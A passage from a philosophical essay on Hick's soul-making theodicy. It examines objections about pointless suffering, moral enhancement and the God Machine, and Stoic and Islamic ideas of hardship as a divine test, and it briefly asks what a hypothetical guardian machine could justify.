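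It is also strange to treat a bad character as an opportunity for achievement. A man who has to fight an urge to hit his children at bedtime makes more effort than a man who has no such urge. Bradford's view implies that his effort has some value, and perhaps it does, but it would still be better if he didn't have the urge.

Kane made a related point against Hick in "The Failure of Soul-Making Theodicy" (1975). The list of virtues that need opposition, which Hemmingsen takes from Kane, was Kane's summary of Hick's view. Kane himself thought that people could develop patience and strength of character just as well by helping a spouse finish a doctoral dissertation as by nursing a child through a long illness. They could learn to cooperate by trying to win a championship together, without a flood destroying their town.

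He is right that these projects demand real effort, but they may not demand everything that a disaster does. Someone who stops digging after an earthquake may leave another person to die, while a team-mate who gives up only lets down the team. Some people discover what they care about only when a life is at stake. This shows that disasters test people more severely, but Hick would also have to show that the severe test makes them better, or makes their goodness so much more valuable that it justifies the harm to the victims.

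### The freedom to fall

Philosophers have had much the same argument about human beings since 2008, when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed that people should look for biomedical ways to make themselves more moral, such as drugs or genetic changes that increase sympathy and the sense of fairness. They feared that science was giving small groups the power to do enormous harm, and that moral education alone was too slow to keep up.

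John Harris objected to some kinds of moral enhancement in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011). He feared that they would make wrongdoing impossible, and he saw no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris preferred to improve people morally through education and better reasoning, which leave them to decide for themselves.

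Persson and Savulescu replied that good people are not less free than bad ones. Plenty of people could never bring themselves to torture a child, and nobody thinks they have lost an important freedom. If a drug gave a callous man the sympathy other people have by nature, he would still act for reasons, and they would be better reasons. This reply rebuts the claim that enhancement must destroy freedom, and it is consistent with Hick's concession that a perfectly good person could be free. It doesn't refute Hick's value judgement, because Hick can admit that the man on the drug is free and still think his sympathy worth less than sympathy he had worked for.

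Persson and Savulescu went further in "Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine" (2012). The God Machine is an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It ignores minor lies and petty cheating, but if someone intends to commit murder or some other grave wrong, it changes the intention at once, and the person believes he changed his own mind. They accept that he loses some freedom at that moment, but think the loss may be worth it to prevent a murder. People who never form such intentions act exactly as they would without the machine, and so remain as free and as good as they were.

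Someone who never thinks of killing his neighbour seems to deserve no less credit because a machine would have removed the intention if he had formed it. But the machine has a flaw that has little to do with freedom, which is that a man it stops will believe his own conscience stopped him, and he may believe this every time. In Hick's imaginary world, by contrast, the murderer's knife turns to paper, so he finds out what he was willing to do. A guardian that blocked the blow but left the intention alone would save the victim just as well, and the attacker could still be ashamed of what he had tried to do.

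The God Machine prevents crimes but does not make anyone virtuous. A drug that people chose to take might make them virtuous, and it would not clearly belong to either of the two kinds of virtue Hick contrasts. Suppose Ruth, at twenty, had hated her own temper and asked for a safe treatment that would make her patient. Her patience would be given, in the sense that she did not struggle for it, but she would have judged herself honestly and decided to change. No one would have brainwashed her, so Mele's objection would not apply. She would have less to be proud of than the Ruth who took forty years, but her children would have grown up with a patient mother.

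## Can soul-making explain suffering that builds nothing?

Hick's argument works best for hardships that someone can learn from, such as a failed examination. But a great deal of suffering appears to serve no constructive purpose, because there is too much of it, it is the wrong kind, or it falls on the wrong people. Hick called this dysteleological suffering, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. In a passage from *Evil and the God of Love* that Hemmingsen quotes, Hick concedes that although a moderate amount of pain may help people to develop, they often suffer in amounts "exceeding anything that could be rationally intended".

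### Early deaths, ruined lives and a burned fawn

Soon after Hick's book came out, the philosopher Roland Puccetti attacked it in *The Loving God* (1967). He thought Hick was wise to abandon older explanations of evil, such as the fall of man, but did not think the new one succeeded either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him on people who die too soon. A baby with a fatal disease cannot form a character through free choices. An adult who dies suddenly of a stroke has had years to grow, but has no time to respond to the stroke itself.

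Hick usually replies that hardship offers people an opportunity to grow but doesn't guarantee that they will. This accounts for a man who turns bitter after losing his job, but not for the baby, who had no opportunity to grow. Her death might make her parents more compassionate, but the victim-centred constraint forbids justifying it by their improvement. Richard Swinburne suggests that being of use to others is itself a good for the victim. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission might agree, but a baby can neither volunteer nor know that she has been useful.

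Other people survive their suffering, but it wrecks them. The philosopher Marilyn Adams calls an evil horrendous if taking part in it gives a person reason to doubt whether her life could be a great good to her on the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her examples, which include slow starvation and torture meant to make someone's personality disintegrate. Such torture is especially awkward for Hick because the torturer aims to destroy what suffering is supposed to build. Telling a survivor that she had failed to take an opportunity would be cruel, and it would be false if the torture had left her unable to respond any better.

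Suffering also seems to fall at random. William Rowe makes this objection in "Paradox and Promise" (1991), an essay on Hick's theodicy. Rowe says the worst suffering falls on the innocent and the guilty alike, and on some people so relentlessly that it can only damage them. If it fell instead on people who stubbornly resisted moral growth, he says, we might suppose that God was trying to get through to them.

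Earp compares the world to a playroom that a parent prepares for two children. The parent could pad every surface and serve ice cream all day, but the children would learn very little. A better parent might leave out a bat and ball, knowing that one child could hit the other with the bat. No loving parent would occasionally poison the children's food so that one of them fell ill or died. Earp thinks Hick explains why God would not choose the padded room, but not why the world contains anything like the poison. He adds that some people meet disaster after disaster until they despair, while others have hardly any trouble. This might matter less if humanity as a whole were learning from this suffering, but Hick rejects that idea. Hick thinks each person makes an individual pilgrimage, and that people four thousand years ago probably lived on much the same moral level as people today.

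Rowe's best-known example, from "The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism" (1979), involves no people. Lightning starts a fire in a distant forest. The fire traps a fawn and burns it horribly, and the fawn lies in agony for days before it dies. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, recalls that nothing else he wrote received nearly as much attention. Human free will does not explain the fire, because nobody started it. The fawn has no moral character to develop, and nobody is there to feel sorry for it. Rowe claims that its suffering seems pointless, though he does not claim to prove that it was. He also claims that it is reasonable to believe that at least some of the vast amount of suffering like it really is pointless.

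Hick argued that pain warns animals of danger, and that their existence helps make the world look like a natural order that runs without God, which people need for epistemic distance. But a warning is useless to a fawn that can no longer move, and the world would look just as natural if badly burned animals lost consciousness within a minute.

### Hick's appeal to mystery

Hick admitted that he could not find a purpose in every case of suffering, and Puccetti thought that in doing so he had conceded the argument. The charge, as *A Premature Farewell to Theism* (Yandell, 1969) summarises it, is that theists either explain evil away or say that it cannot be explained at all. In *God, Evil and Mystery*, Hick (1968) replied that Puccetti's summary of the appeal to mystery left out a crucial part of the theodicy, which is that people may benefit from being unable to see God's reasons.

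To show why, Hick imagines a world in which people suffer only when they deserve it or need it in order to grow, and everybody knows this. If a man there broke his leg, his neighbours would conclude either that God was punishing him or that he needed the injury to grow. By setting the bone, they would be interfering with justice or with his growth. So they would feel no deep sympathy for him, and no one would organise relief or make sacrifices for people in trouble. Hick says that when we feel compassion, we assume "that the suffering is not deserved and that it is bad for the sufferer". If he is right, people can become compassionate only in a world where a lot of suffering looks undeserved and harmful.

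He makes a similar argument about rewards. If good people always prospered and bad people always suffered, everyone would have a selfish reason to behave well. He thinks virtue must sometimes go unrewarded for people to be able to do right simply because it is right.

These arguments are cleverer than a plain appeal to God's wisdom, because Hick doesn't have to find a use for each misfortune. Rowe calls it ludicrous to suppose that preventing any particular evil would have stunted somebody's moral growth. Hick can agree, because on his account the benefit comes from living in a world where misfortune follows no moral pattern. One child's illness may do nobody any good, even though the benefit would be lost in a world without any such misfortunes.

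### Does the suffering have to be useless, or only look it?

In *Evil and the Concept of God* (1968), Edward Madden and Peter Hare replied to Hick by pointing out that a man can feel intense compassion for his wife in labour even though he thinks her pain is unavoidable and will end in something good. The teaching notes *Madden and Hare* object that this ignores half of Hick's claim, which was about help and sacrifice as well as sympathy. The cases also differ because the pain of labour does not produce the baby, so a midwife can relieve it and the parents will still have their child. In Hick's imaginary world, the pain itself produces the good, so relieving it would remove the good.

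Their reply to the argument about rewards is stronger. God could reward people for their motives, so someone who helped a neighbour only for the reward would not get it. People would then have every encouragement to care about their neighbours for their own sake.

A more serious difficulty is that Hick's imaginary world differs from ours in two ways. It contains no useless suffering, and its inhabitants know this. Only their knowledge stops them from helping each other. If God prevented all useless suffering but people could not tell, they would still see illnesses that looked undeserved and harmful, and they would still pity the sick and look for cures. So even if people need to believe that some suffering is useless, it does not follow that any has to be useless.

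Rowe's essay appears in the same volume as Zagzebski's *Critical response* (1991) and a reply by Hick. The philosopher William Hasker has defended a very similar argument at greater length, and Kraay's *God and Gratuitous Evil (Part II)* (2016) sets out the debate over it. Hasker thinks that if God prevented all pointless evil, people would find out, because God wants them to know what he is like, including that he prevents such evil. If God hid this, he would be running a "massive disinformation campaign". Rowe answers that people's ignorance of God's policy would surely be better than a world full of pointless horrors, and that many theists already expect God to wait until the next life before making his nature clear.

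Hick cannot easily side with Hasker and say that God must not leave people mistaken about whether he prevents useless suffering. If God exists, epistemic distance already leaves many reasonable people wrong about whether he exists, which matters far more than being wrong about the purpose of an illness.

God would not need to fake anything either. People do not notice the absence of diseases that never existed, though sailors might notice if nobody ever drowned, because they know what storms do to boats. Human beings don't catch myxomatosis, which kills rabbits, yet nobody concludes that someone is protecting us or stops feeling sorry for the sick. If children had never been able to get cancer, that would have seemed equally natural. If God intervened case by case, curing only the patients whom illness would have crushed, doctors might eventually see a pattern. He could avoid that by making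 human bodies and minds a little tougher from the beginning.

Dore, the philosopher whose phrase Hemmingsen borrowed, had a different objection to a world without useless suffering. He imagined God preventing any suffering to which people would respond badly. Dore argued that if I then chose to help you, I could not have refused, because God would have prevented your suffering if I had been going to refuse. Allan (2015), in *The Soul-Making Theodicy*, replies that this confuses the opportunities I get with my freedom in using them. A teacher who knows her class well might ask each question only of a pupil she is sure will try to answer it, but the pupil still answers freely. Allan's reply assumes that God can know in advance what a free person would do, which some philosophers doubt.

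It is also doubtful that people who thought all suffering had a purpose would stop helping. Many theists believe that God allows no pointless evil, and they feel as strongly as anyone that they ought to relieve suffering. Hasker answers that they have overlooked a tension in their beliefs, and that some theists have in fact let the belief weaken their sense of duty. Kraay thinks the first point begs the question, since the critics deny that there is any tension. Believers can also think that God allowed a neighbour's illness so that they would help. Hick's prediction fits people who think they know the purpose of an illness and that help would defeat that purpose, but few believers are so sure about either.

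### How much would be enough?

If Hick is right that people need some really useless suffering, then that suffering may seem to have a use after all. Hasker responds by comparing pointless evils to applause. Any one member of an audience could stop clapping without spoiling the applause, but if everyone stopped there would be none. Similarly, God could prevent any one pointless evil without loss, but not all of them.

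Madden and Hare thought a tiny fraction of the world's unnecessary suffering would be enough to keep compassion alive. They added that unjust suffering also causes massive resentment, which probably outweighs the compassion.

Hick thought that once God started removing evils, there would be no clear place to stop. If God had removed Hitler in infancy, people might now complain about Mussolini, and so on until God had removed every evil and most human freedom. Madden and Hare call this a slippery-slope fallacy. God could calculate the effect of each removal and stop at the point where soul-making worked best. People would still complain, but their complaints would have a good answer. Hick is probably right that people judge evils by comparison, and that in a gentler world they would describe a broken arm in the words we keep for atrocities. But they would still be far better off suffering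 a broken arm than an atrocity.

Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher of religion, offers a better defense of God. He argues that there may be no smallest amount of evil that would serve God's purposes. Wherever God drew the line, slightly less evil would have worked just as well, so he has to choose an arbitrary amount. Similarly, a judge cannot explain why a robber should serve exactly ten years rather than a day less, and we don't call the sentence unjust for that reason. But she could not defend a sentence of sixty years in the same way. Van Inwagen's argument explains why the amount of suffering need not be exactly right, but it does little to answer a critic who thinks the amount is wildly excessive. Kraay notes that many of van Inwagen's critics make this objection. If a few hundred cases of childhood cancer a year would keep people compassionate, uncertainty about the precise number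 does not justify hundreds of thousands.

The kind of suffering matters as well as the amount. One of Hasker's critics suggests that people could learn compassion by responding to the harm they do each other, without earthquakes or disease. Hick's argument from compassion helps least with suffering that nobody learns about, because such suffering cannot move anyone to pity. Rowe's fawn, for example, dies alone, and animals were dying in pain for hundreds of millions of years before there were any people.

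### If suffering is useful, why relieve it?

Soul-making seems to give people a reason to leave each other's suffering alone, and even to cause it. But almost everyone thinks we should relieve suffering when we can, and should not infect a neighbour with a disease to make him brave. Dore, a theist, tried to reconcile these duties with the theodicy.

In his earliest attempt, he argued that when a doctor cures a patient who was bearing an illness courageously, the world loses some courage but gains the doctor's act of kindness, which is worth at least as much. In Allan's example, the suffering is worth −10 and the courage +15, for a total of +5, so curing the patient is better if the cure is worth more than +5.

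But courage that lasts longer is presumably worth more. Suppose that the patient's illness and her courage together add 5 units of value a year, and that curing her is worth 8. The doctor should then cure an illness that would last one year, since 8 is more than 5, but not one that would last two, since 8 is less than 10. The duty to cure an illness would weaken as the illness got worse, which is absurd. Dore saw similar problems himself. For example, if one woman's illness would bring out the best in enough of her neighbours, nobody would have to cure her.

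In the same 1970 article, he therefore proposed that human beings, but not God, have a plain duty to relieve suffering and not to cause it, whatever virtues it might inspire. One person can change the world's total of suffering and virtue only by a tiny fraction, so a person who follows this duty prevents little virtue, but God would prevent an enormous amount by following it.

Allan answers with the example of a biologist who could release a gas that would cause severe genetic malformations in countless future generations. The gas would greatly change the total amount of suffering, and no doubt of courage too. Nobody thinks this gives the biologist more right to release it. If anything, people think greater power to relieve suffering brings a stricter duty to relieve it. The objection applies fully to a guardian, which would have far more power than the biologist and, if Dore were right,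 would therefore be freer to let people suffer.

In his third attempt, in 1974, Dore argued that God may allow suffering that people may not, because God knows that soul-making is worth it. Believers accept this only on faith, and people should not do something that looks wrong on faith alone. There is some sense in this. A surgeon may cut a patient open, but a passer-by who merely trusts that surgery is good for people may not. Allan grants that the argument makes the believer's position consistent, but complains that Dore no longer offers a theodicy, because he now asks people to take the justification on faith.

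Hemmingsen objects that Hick must limit how far a society should improve. This objection also applies to the argument from compassion, since on that argument reformers who eliminated apparently useless suffering would harm their descendants. Hick might say that people become good by trying to build a just world, even if it would be a pity for them to succeed. Hemmingsen replies that nobody acts well by working for a result they expect to be worse, and that such reformers would be sacrificing future people's growth for their own. This is a remote worry for human beings, since someone who cures malaria leaves plenty of other occasions for compassion. It would matter more for a guardian that could eliminate all apparently useless suffering.

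D. Z. Phillips, a Welsh philosopher of religion, objected to the whole approach, most fully in *The Problem of Evil and the Problem of God* (2004). He thought theodicies of this sort corrupt compassion by treating one person's suffering as a chance for another to improve. A Good Samaritan who found the wounded traveller and thanked God for the opportunity might still bandage the wounds, but he would be thinking about himself instead of the traveller. Phillips also thought that some suffering is so terrible that it is wrong even to ask what use it might have.

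Hick can partly answer this, because people can bandage a stranger without thinking about a theodicy. But this answer is uncomfortable for him, since it means his explanation does the least harm when people forget it.

Hick in turn criticized Phillips, who did not believe that people literally survive death and understood eternal life as a way of living now. Hick thought this was bad news for most of the human race. A fortunate few may find peace in their lifetimes, but people crushed by poverty, disease or cruelty would get no second chance. The complaint is fair and shows how much Hick had come to depend on a second chance after death, but it does not show that there is one.

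### What is left for the afterlife to explain

Hick's argument from compassion gives a good reason for misfortune not to follow an obvious moral pattern. It does not show that any suffering must really be useless, let alone that there must be so much useless suffering. It also identifies no benefit to a baby who dies at a week old. Hick's only answer in her case is his belief that soul-making continues after death.

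That belief helps her less than it seems to. If she can do all her growing in a world without pain, it is hard to see why the rest of us need this one. If her next world has its own hardships, she can grow by facing those, but the disease that killed her still contributed nothing. Heaven might make up for the disease, but that would not justify it, just as a father who beats his daughter does not justify the beating by later buying her toys. Madden and Hare call treating such compensation as a justification the "it could be worse" fallacy.

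The afterlife makes Hick's position fairer in one respect. If everyone eventually reaches the same unending good, and people reach it partly by learning compassion in a world of random misfortune, then the baby shares in what her death helped make possible, and God has not simply used her to benefit others. But this depends on a life after death, which Hick could hope for but not demonstrate, and on his claim that the misfortune had to be real.

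## How did Stoic and Islamic thinkers understand hardship as a test of good people?

Stoic philosophers in the Roman Empire, and later many Muslim thinkers, believed that God uses hardship to test good people. A test can have several purposes. A wrestling match can show how strong a wrestler already is, make her stronger, or give her the chance to win a medal. Hardship might likewise reveal a person's character, form it, or let them earn a reward. Hick's theodicy is mainly about forming character, but Stoic and Islamic writers appeal to all three purposes, often without separating them.

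### Seneca's strict father

The Roman Stoic Seneca, who died in AD 65, wrote *On Providence* for his friend Lucilius, who had asked why so many misfortunes happen to good people if providence rules the world. Seneca answers that God treats good people as a strict father treats his sons. Mothers want to cuddle their children and keep them out of the sun, he says, while fathers set them to work early, even on holidays, until they sweat and sometimes cry. He also contrasts sons with the household's slave boys, much as Hick would later contrast children with pets. The master is amused by cheek from the slave boys that he would never accept from his own children. On this view, God is not favouring bad people when they live in luxury.

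Many of Seneca's examples describe how hardship forms character. Athletes grow weak without opponents, and trees that stand in the wind put down firmer roots than trees in a sheltered valley. A man who has always lived behind glazed windows, with hot air under his floors, cannot stand a light breeze. A recruit turns pale at the thought of a wound, while a veteran looks calmly at his own blood. Seneca also thinks that everyone meets misfortune eventually, so the people God seems to spare are becoming less able to bear it.

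In other passages, hardship reveals a character that is already there. Seneca compares a fortunate man to the only entrant at the Olympic games, who gets the crown without a victory. Nobody, including the man himself, knows what he can do, and Seneca says that some people seek out misfortune to learn this about themselves. But the untested man may be just as good as the tested one. Seneca admits that soldiers who come home unwounded may have fought as bravely as the wounded.

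If hardship only reveals character, it needs further justification, because exile and bereavement are a lot to suffer for self-knowledge. Seneca suggests that good people suffer partly to teach others how to endure suffering. He also suggests that the gods enjoy watching, and imagines their joy at the death of Cato, the Roman senator who killed himself rather than submit to Julius Caesar. But even a strict father would not be a good one if he put his son through an ordeal because he enjoyed the sight.

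### If only vice is evil

Seneca's most important claim is that "no evil can befall a good man". The Stoics held that virtue is the only real good and vice the only real evil. They thought it reasonable to prefer health to sickness and wealth to poverty, but did not think a person's life went any worse without health or wealth. Seneca adds that God makes this plain by letting some good men go blind and a pimp get rich. If only wicked people went blind, blindness would look like an evil.

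This makes the Stoic view logically stronger than Hick's. Hick accepts that terrible things happen to good people and has to find a good that outweighs them, which is why he needs an afterlife. A Stoic denies that anything terrible happens to good people, so there is nothing to outweigh, however much misfortune they suffer. Seneca can therefore leave open whether death ends a person or takes him somewhere else.

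On the Stoic view, only vice can really harm people. Poverty is harmless, but being cowardly or bitter about it is a vice. Seneca says that misfortune is an evil only to someone who bears it badly. Training people to face hardship therefore protects them by helping them bear it well.

Epictetus, who was born a slave and taught a generation or two after Seneca, gives a practical argument for the same premise in the *Discourses*. If land and clothes were real goods, he says, it would be in my interest to take my neighbour's field or steal a coat from the public baths, and I would have reason to hate Zeus for allowing me to lose anything. This argument does not show that the Stoic premise is true, though he may be right that believing it would make people more honest and pious.

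The premise is very hard to believe. Seneca's own list of supposed misfortunes includes burying one's wife and children. He says Regulus, a Roman general tortured by his enemies, was better off than the rich and sleepless Maecenas. He also says most people would choose to be Regulus, which is surely false. On the death of children, he remarks that good men have sometimes put their own children to death. He also admires the philosopher Demetrius for telling the gods that they may have his children, since he brought them up for them. Neither remark considers what the children lose. A theory about how good men bear misfortune has little to offer a baby, who is too young to bear anything well or badly.

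The Stoic premise that vice is the only evil also leaves the problem of evil unsolved, because it means that the wicked suffer evil instead of the good, and many people are wicked. Seneca says that God protects good men from crimes, greed and lust, so Lucilius might have asked why God does not protect everyone. Seneca comes closest to answering when he says that a craftsman cannot change his materials and that some minds are made from sluggish material.

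Seneca also has God tell good men that he could not spare them hardship, so he gave them the strength to face it. Epictetus says the gods would have put more things in our power if they had been able to. A God with such limits is easier to excuse than an omnipotent one. But this excuse fits badly with the rest of Seneca's essay, because a trainer who thinks hard exercise is good for his athletes has no reason to apologise for not cancelling it.

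### Epictetus's wrestling trainer

In a few lines, Epictetus treats hardship as a test that both reveals and forms character. He begins by saying that difficulties show what people are. He then tells his student to think of God as a trainer who has matched him with a rough young wrestler to make him an Olympic champion, which he cannot become without sweat.

Epictetus tells his student that no one has had a more profitable difficulty, provided the student is willing to treat it as an athlete treats a sparring partner. Hick also treats hardship as only an opportunity. In the translation titled *How should we struggle against difficulties?*, Epictetus then compares the student to a scout on his way to Rome and points out that nobody sends a coward to scout, implying that hardship is a sign of confidence in the person who faces it. Seneca similarly says that generals give the most dangerous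 missions to their best soldiers.

Both philosophers add that a person who finds life unbearable may end it, so the test is voluntary only in the bleak sense that a person can refuse it by dying.

### Trial in the Qur'an

The Qur'an has several words for trial. *Ibtila* means putting someone to the test. *Fitna* can also mean temptation or civil strife, and Arabic dictionaries connect it with melting gold to test its purity. Seneca makes the same comparison when he says that fire tries gold and misfortune tries brave men.

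In Qur'an 2:155, God tells believers that he will test them with fear, hunger and the loss of property, lives and crops, and promises good news to those who are patient, which points to a reward. Tim Winter, in *Evil and Suffering*, also finds soul-making in the Qur'an, citing this verse and 29:69, in which God promises to guide those who struggle for his sake.

Other verses are closer to the idea that tests reveal character. Verse 29:2 asks whether people think they can say "We believe" without being tested. The next verse says that God tested earlier peoples too, and will know who is truthful and who is lying. Verse 67:2 says that God created death and life to test which people are best in deeds. *Tafsir al-Tabari*, a commentary by a scholar who died in 923, explains that God looks to see who is more obedient and quicker to seek his approval.

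An all-knowing God has nothing to learn from a test, and the versions collected in *Quran 29:3 Translations* handle this in different ways. In one, God "knows" who is truthful. In another he will "ascertain" it, and in a third he will "make evident" who is truthful. If God makes it evident, human beings learn something from the test. A test also turns a hidden disposition into a deed. This matters if God judges people by what they have done and not by what they would have done, because a brave man who never meets danger has done nothing heroic.

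Nasrin Rouzati, in *Evil and Human Suffering in Islamic Thought* (2018), argues that the Qur'an presents suffering as an instrument of God's plan and shows people how to respond to it, rather than treating it as a theoretical problem. Her main example is the prophet Job, who was grateful when he was rich and patient when he was ill. His wealth was a test as much as his illness, and verse 21:35 says that God tests people with both evil and good. In the Qur'an, then, everyone is tested, including people with easy lives, whom Seneca considers untested.

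### Obligation, help and compensation

The Mu'tazilites, a school of Muslim theologians that began in the eighth century, developed the idea of earning a reward into a theory. They held that people can use reason to tell good from evil and that God must act justly by the same standard as everyone else. *Allah's Justice*, a medieval Shi'i text with a commentary, adopts much of their doctrine. It argues that God acts for a purpose and, since he needs nothing, his purpose must be to benefit his creatures. The only lasting benefit is reward in the next life. Reward includes honour, and it is wrong to honour someone who does not deserve it. So God has to give people a chance to deserve it, which he does by placing them under obligation.

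The word for this obligation, *taklif*, comes from a word for trouble. A task counts only if it involves some hardship, so eating a good dinner does not count. People must also know what God asks and be able to do it, so God could not fairly require a disabled man to fly.

This argument resembles Hick's value judgement about hard-won virtue but starts from a firmer premise. God might be able to make someone patient, but he could not make it true that she had earned a prize for patience. Still, an earned prize is better than an unearned one only if earning it adds something to the pleasure of getting it. Saemi and Davison (2020) report in *Salvific Luck in Islamic Theology* that the eleventh-century theologian al-Juwayni, of the rival Ash'arite school, denied that it does. He thought happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so heaven is just as good for someone who has done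 nothing to deserve it.

The Mu'tazilites held that when God sets people a task, he also owes them *lutf*, help that brings them closer to obeying without forcing them. If I want you to do something and know that you will do it only if I write you a friendly letter, I defeat my own purpose by not writing. Likewise, a God who wants people to obey must give them whatever encouragement they need short of compulsion, because a compelled action would earn no reward.

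God also owes compensation, called *'iwad*, for undeserved pain he causes. *Allah's Justice* requires it to exceed the pain by enough to satisfy any rational person. Even generous compensation is not enough, because it would be wrong to hurt someone merely to compensate her. The pain must also help the sufferer or someone else live rightly. The Mu'tazilite theologian 'Abd al-Jabbar, who died around 1025, set similar conditions. As Saemi and Davison explain them, the sufferer must rationally prefer the pain with its compensation to having neither, and the pain must serve a moral purpose that God could not have achieved without it.

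These conditions nearly meet the victim-centred constraint, with which Aslantatar compares the theory of compensation. On the Mu'tazilite view, a sick baby must end up better off overall, but her illness may have been for her parents' sake. That is better than using her and giving her nothing, but it is still a strange bargain because she never agreed to it.

Saeedimehr explains in *The Compensation Theodicy* that compensation can also extend to animals, and Yıldız (2023) applies the theory to the pointless evils that Rowe, Madden and Hare describe. Rowe's burned fawn would therefore be compensated in the next world. But this meets only the requirement of compensating the fawn, and it is still hard to see whom its unwitnessed pain could have helped to live rightly.

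### The three brothers

The Ash'arites rejected the idea that God owes people anything. Their founder, al-Ash'ari, began as a Mu'tazilite, and tradition says he changed his mind over a story about three brothers. Winter calls it the school's founding legend, and Saemi and Davison quote the version told by al-Ghazali (1058–1111), the most famous Ash'arite.

Al-Ghazali tells a story about three brothers. One dies as a child, one grows up to be a good Muslim, and one grows up to be an unbeliever. The child goes to paradise but receives a lower rank than the good adult, and asks God why he did not live long enough to earn more. God answers that the child would have grown up to sin and gone to hell. The unbeliever then asks from hell why God did not let him die as a child too, and al-Ghazali says God would have no answer.

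'Abd al-Jabbar thought obligation was a favour even to someone who would fail. He compared God to a man who throws ropes to two drowning people, knowing that only one will take hold. But a drowning man who ignores a rope is no worse off than if nobody had thrown it, whereas the unbeliever is far worse off than if he had died young. The unbeliever is more like a man standing safely on a river bank. Someone who knows he will drown pushes him into a swimming race because the swimmers who get across will win a prize.

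Saemi and Davison defend 'Abd al-Jabbar on the question of justice. They argue that the unbeliever deserves punishment for what he did and the child does not, even if the child was lucky to die before doing the same. Even if they are right, this does not show that God was kind to let the unbeliever grow up. 'Abd al-Jabbar himself admitted that such a man would have chosen to die early. Saemi and Davison suggest that God may have to accept some losses to offer people the highest good at all. This justifies God's treatment of the successful brother better than his treatment of the one in hell.

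A Mu'tazilite could avoid part of the difficulty by refusing to say that God let the child die to save him from sin. God might have had some other purpose for the early death, and would compensate the child for it. The unbeliever could then no longer complain that God had treated his brother by a different rule, though he could still complain that God had given him a test knowing he would fail.

The Ash'arites concluded that people should not judge God by human standards. In their view, right and wrong depend on what God commands, and God does not act for purposes as people do. They held that he could have sent tyrants to paradise, but that he has promised to reward the good and keeps his promises. Winter observes that an Ash'arite may recommend soul-making but does not depend on it, and so need not explain suffering that serves no purpose. The Ash'arites' position is consistent, but they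 give up looking for reasons that people could recognise as good. A guardian could not take the same position, because people would be right to judge a machine they had built by human standards.

### Al-Ghazali and Rumi

Al-Ghazali used the story of the three brothers to argue that God need not serve his creatures' interests. Yet in *The Revival of the Religious Sciences* he wrote that nothing more wonderful than the existing world is possible, and that everything God distributes, including sadness, weakness and unbelief, is exactly as it should be. He argued that God would be miserly and unjust if he could have made something better but withheld it, and powerless if he could not have made it.

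Rouzati notes that critics accused al-Ghazali of limiting God's power. Al-Ghazali also seems to hold God to a standard of generosity, which is what the Ash'arites objected to in the Mu'tazilites. Perhaps he meant that the world is perfect as a whole, even though some people do badly in it. That would make his two positions compatible, though it would not make the brother in hell any better off.

Rouzati thinks al-Ghazali's aim was practical. The passage comes from a book about trusting God, and he had reason to value such trust. At the height of his career in Baghdad, he began to doubt that his learning had brought him any closer to God, but he could not bring himself to give up his post. After about six months of indecision, he fell ill and could not speak, eat or drink. He then gave up his position and wealth and left for Damascus. In Rouzati's account, the illness helped to transform him.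 His story is a good example of suffering forming someone's character, but it is one man's experience, and he already wanted to change.

The Sufi poet Rumi (1207–1273) was more direct about how suffering forms people. In one of his best-known stories, a chickpea keeps jumping out of a pot of boiling water and asks the cook why she is tormenting it. She pushes it back with her ladle and explains that she is boiling it to give it flavour, not because she hates it. The chickpea then agrees to boil gladly and asks her to help. Rumi also says that a person beats a rug to get the dust out, not out of anger at the rug.

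### Can a test work when people know about it?

Seneca, Epictetus and the Qur'an all tell people that God is testing them. In Hick's theodicy, people can't be sure they are being tested, because epistemic distance leaves them unsure whether God exists. Whether knowing about the test spoils it depends on what the test is for.

If hardship is a way to earn a reward, people have to know about the task or be able to find out about it. *Allah's Justice* makes this a condition of fair obligation. Knowing that hardship is training need not spoil the training. A wrestler who knows that his trainer chose his opponent still gets stronger. Epictetus tells his student to remember that God is a trainer because he thinks this will help the student use the difficulty well. Demetrius's only complaint to the gods is that they did not tell him their will sooner, since he would have volunteered. In Rumi's parable,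 the chickpea stops trying to escape only when it knows what the boiling is for.

Knowledge may make the hardship easier to bear, which could help but could also weaken the hardship's effect. In *Reducing Believers' Suffering from Qāḍī ʿAbd al-Jabbār's View Point*, Dehghaninejad and Dehghani Ashkezari report that 'Abd al-Jabbar wanted to relieve believers' suffering by changing how they thought about it. In his view, believers should expect compensation and not assume that God was punishing them.

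People can spoil a test of character by behaving well only while they are being tested. A shop assistant who knows that the next customer is an inspector will be polite, whatever he is like on other days. The trials in the Qur'an are harder to fake because they last a lifetime and include good fortune, so a person is always being tested. The losses are also real. A man who stays patient through a famine to impress God has still gone hungry, and if he stays patient for forty years, it becomes hard to say that he was only pretending. He may still be doing it for the reward, but an all-knowing God could tell.

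These texts are exhortations and do not measure whether the tests work. Seneca's examples are heroes remembered for bearing misfortune well, and he does not count the people it broke. The texts do show that people can know hardship has a purpose without finding the idea of a test absurd. Such people also know less than the word "test" suggests. A believer may be sure that God is testing her without knowing why her crops failed this year or how long the trial will last.

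Hick feared that people who thought suffering was good for its victims would stop feeling compassion. Seneca partly supports this fear, since he promises to persuade Lucilius never to pity a good man. Islamic teaching does not support it, because someone else's hunger can be a test of whether a believer will feed him. Winter points out that Muslims who believe that good and evil both come by God's decree still have a duty to relieve suffering.

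Both traditions also assume that the tester is wise and good. Seneca says that a soldier sent on a dangerous mission does not complain of harsh treatment, but says that the general has judged him well. A soldier who thought the general was careless with lives would have no reason to feel honoured.

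## Do people who suffer become stronger or better?

To find out what hardship usually does to people, researchers have to compare everyone who suffered, not only heroes like Seneca's, with people who had easier lives. Psychologists have done this with bereavements, illnesses, assaults and other hardships that nobody arranged for anyone's benefit. Most of them have measured resilience, which means staying well or recovering after hardship, but Hick's argument is about moral character, such as compassion, honesty and courage. Someone can recover well and still be dishonest or cruel, so evidence about resilience doesn't settle whether hardship makes people good.

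### No adversity, some and a lot

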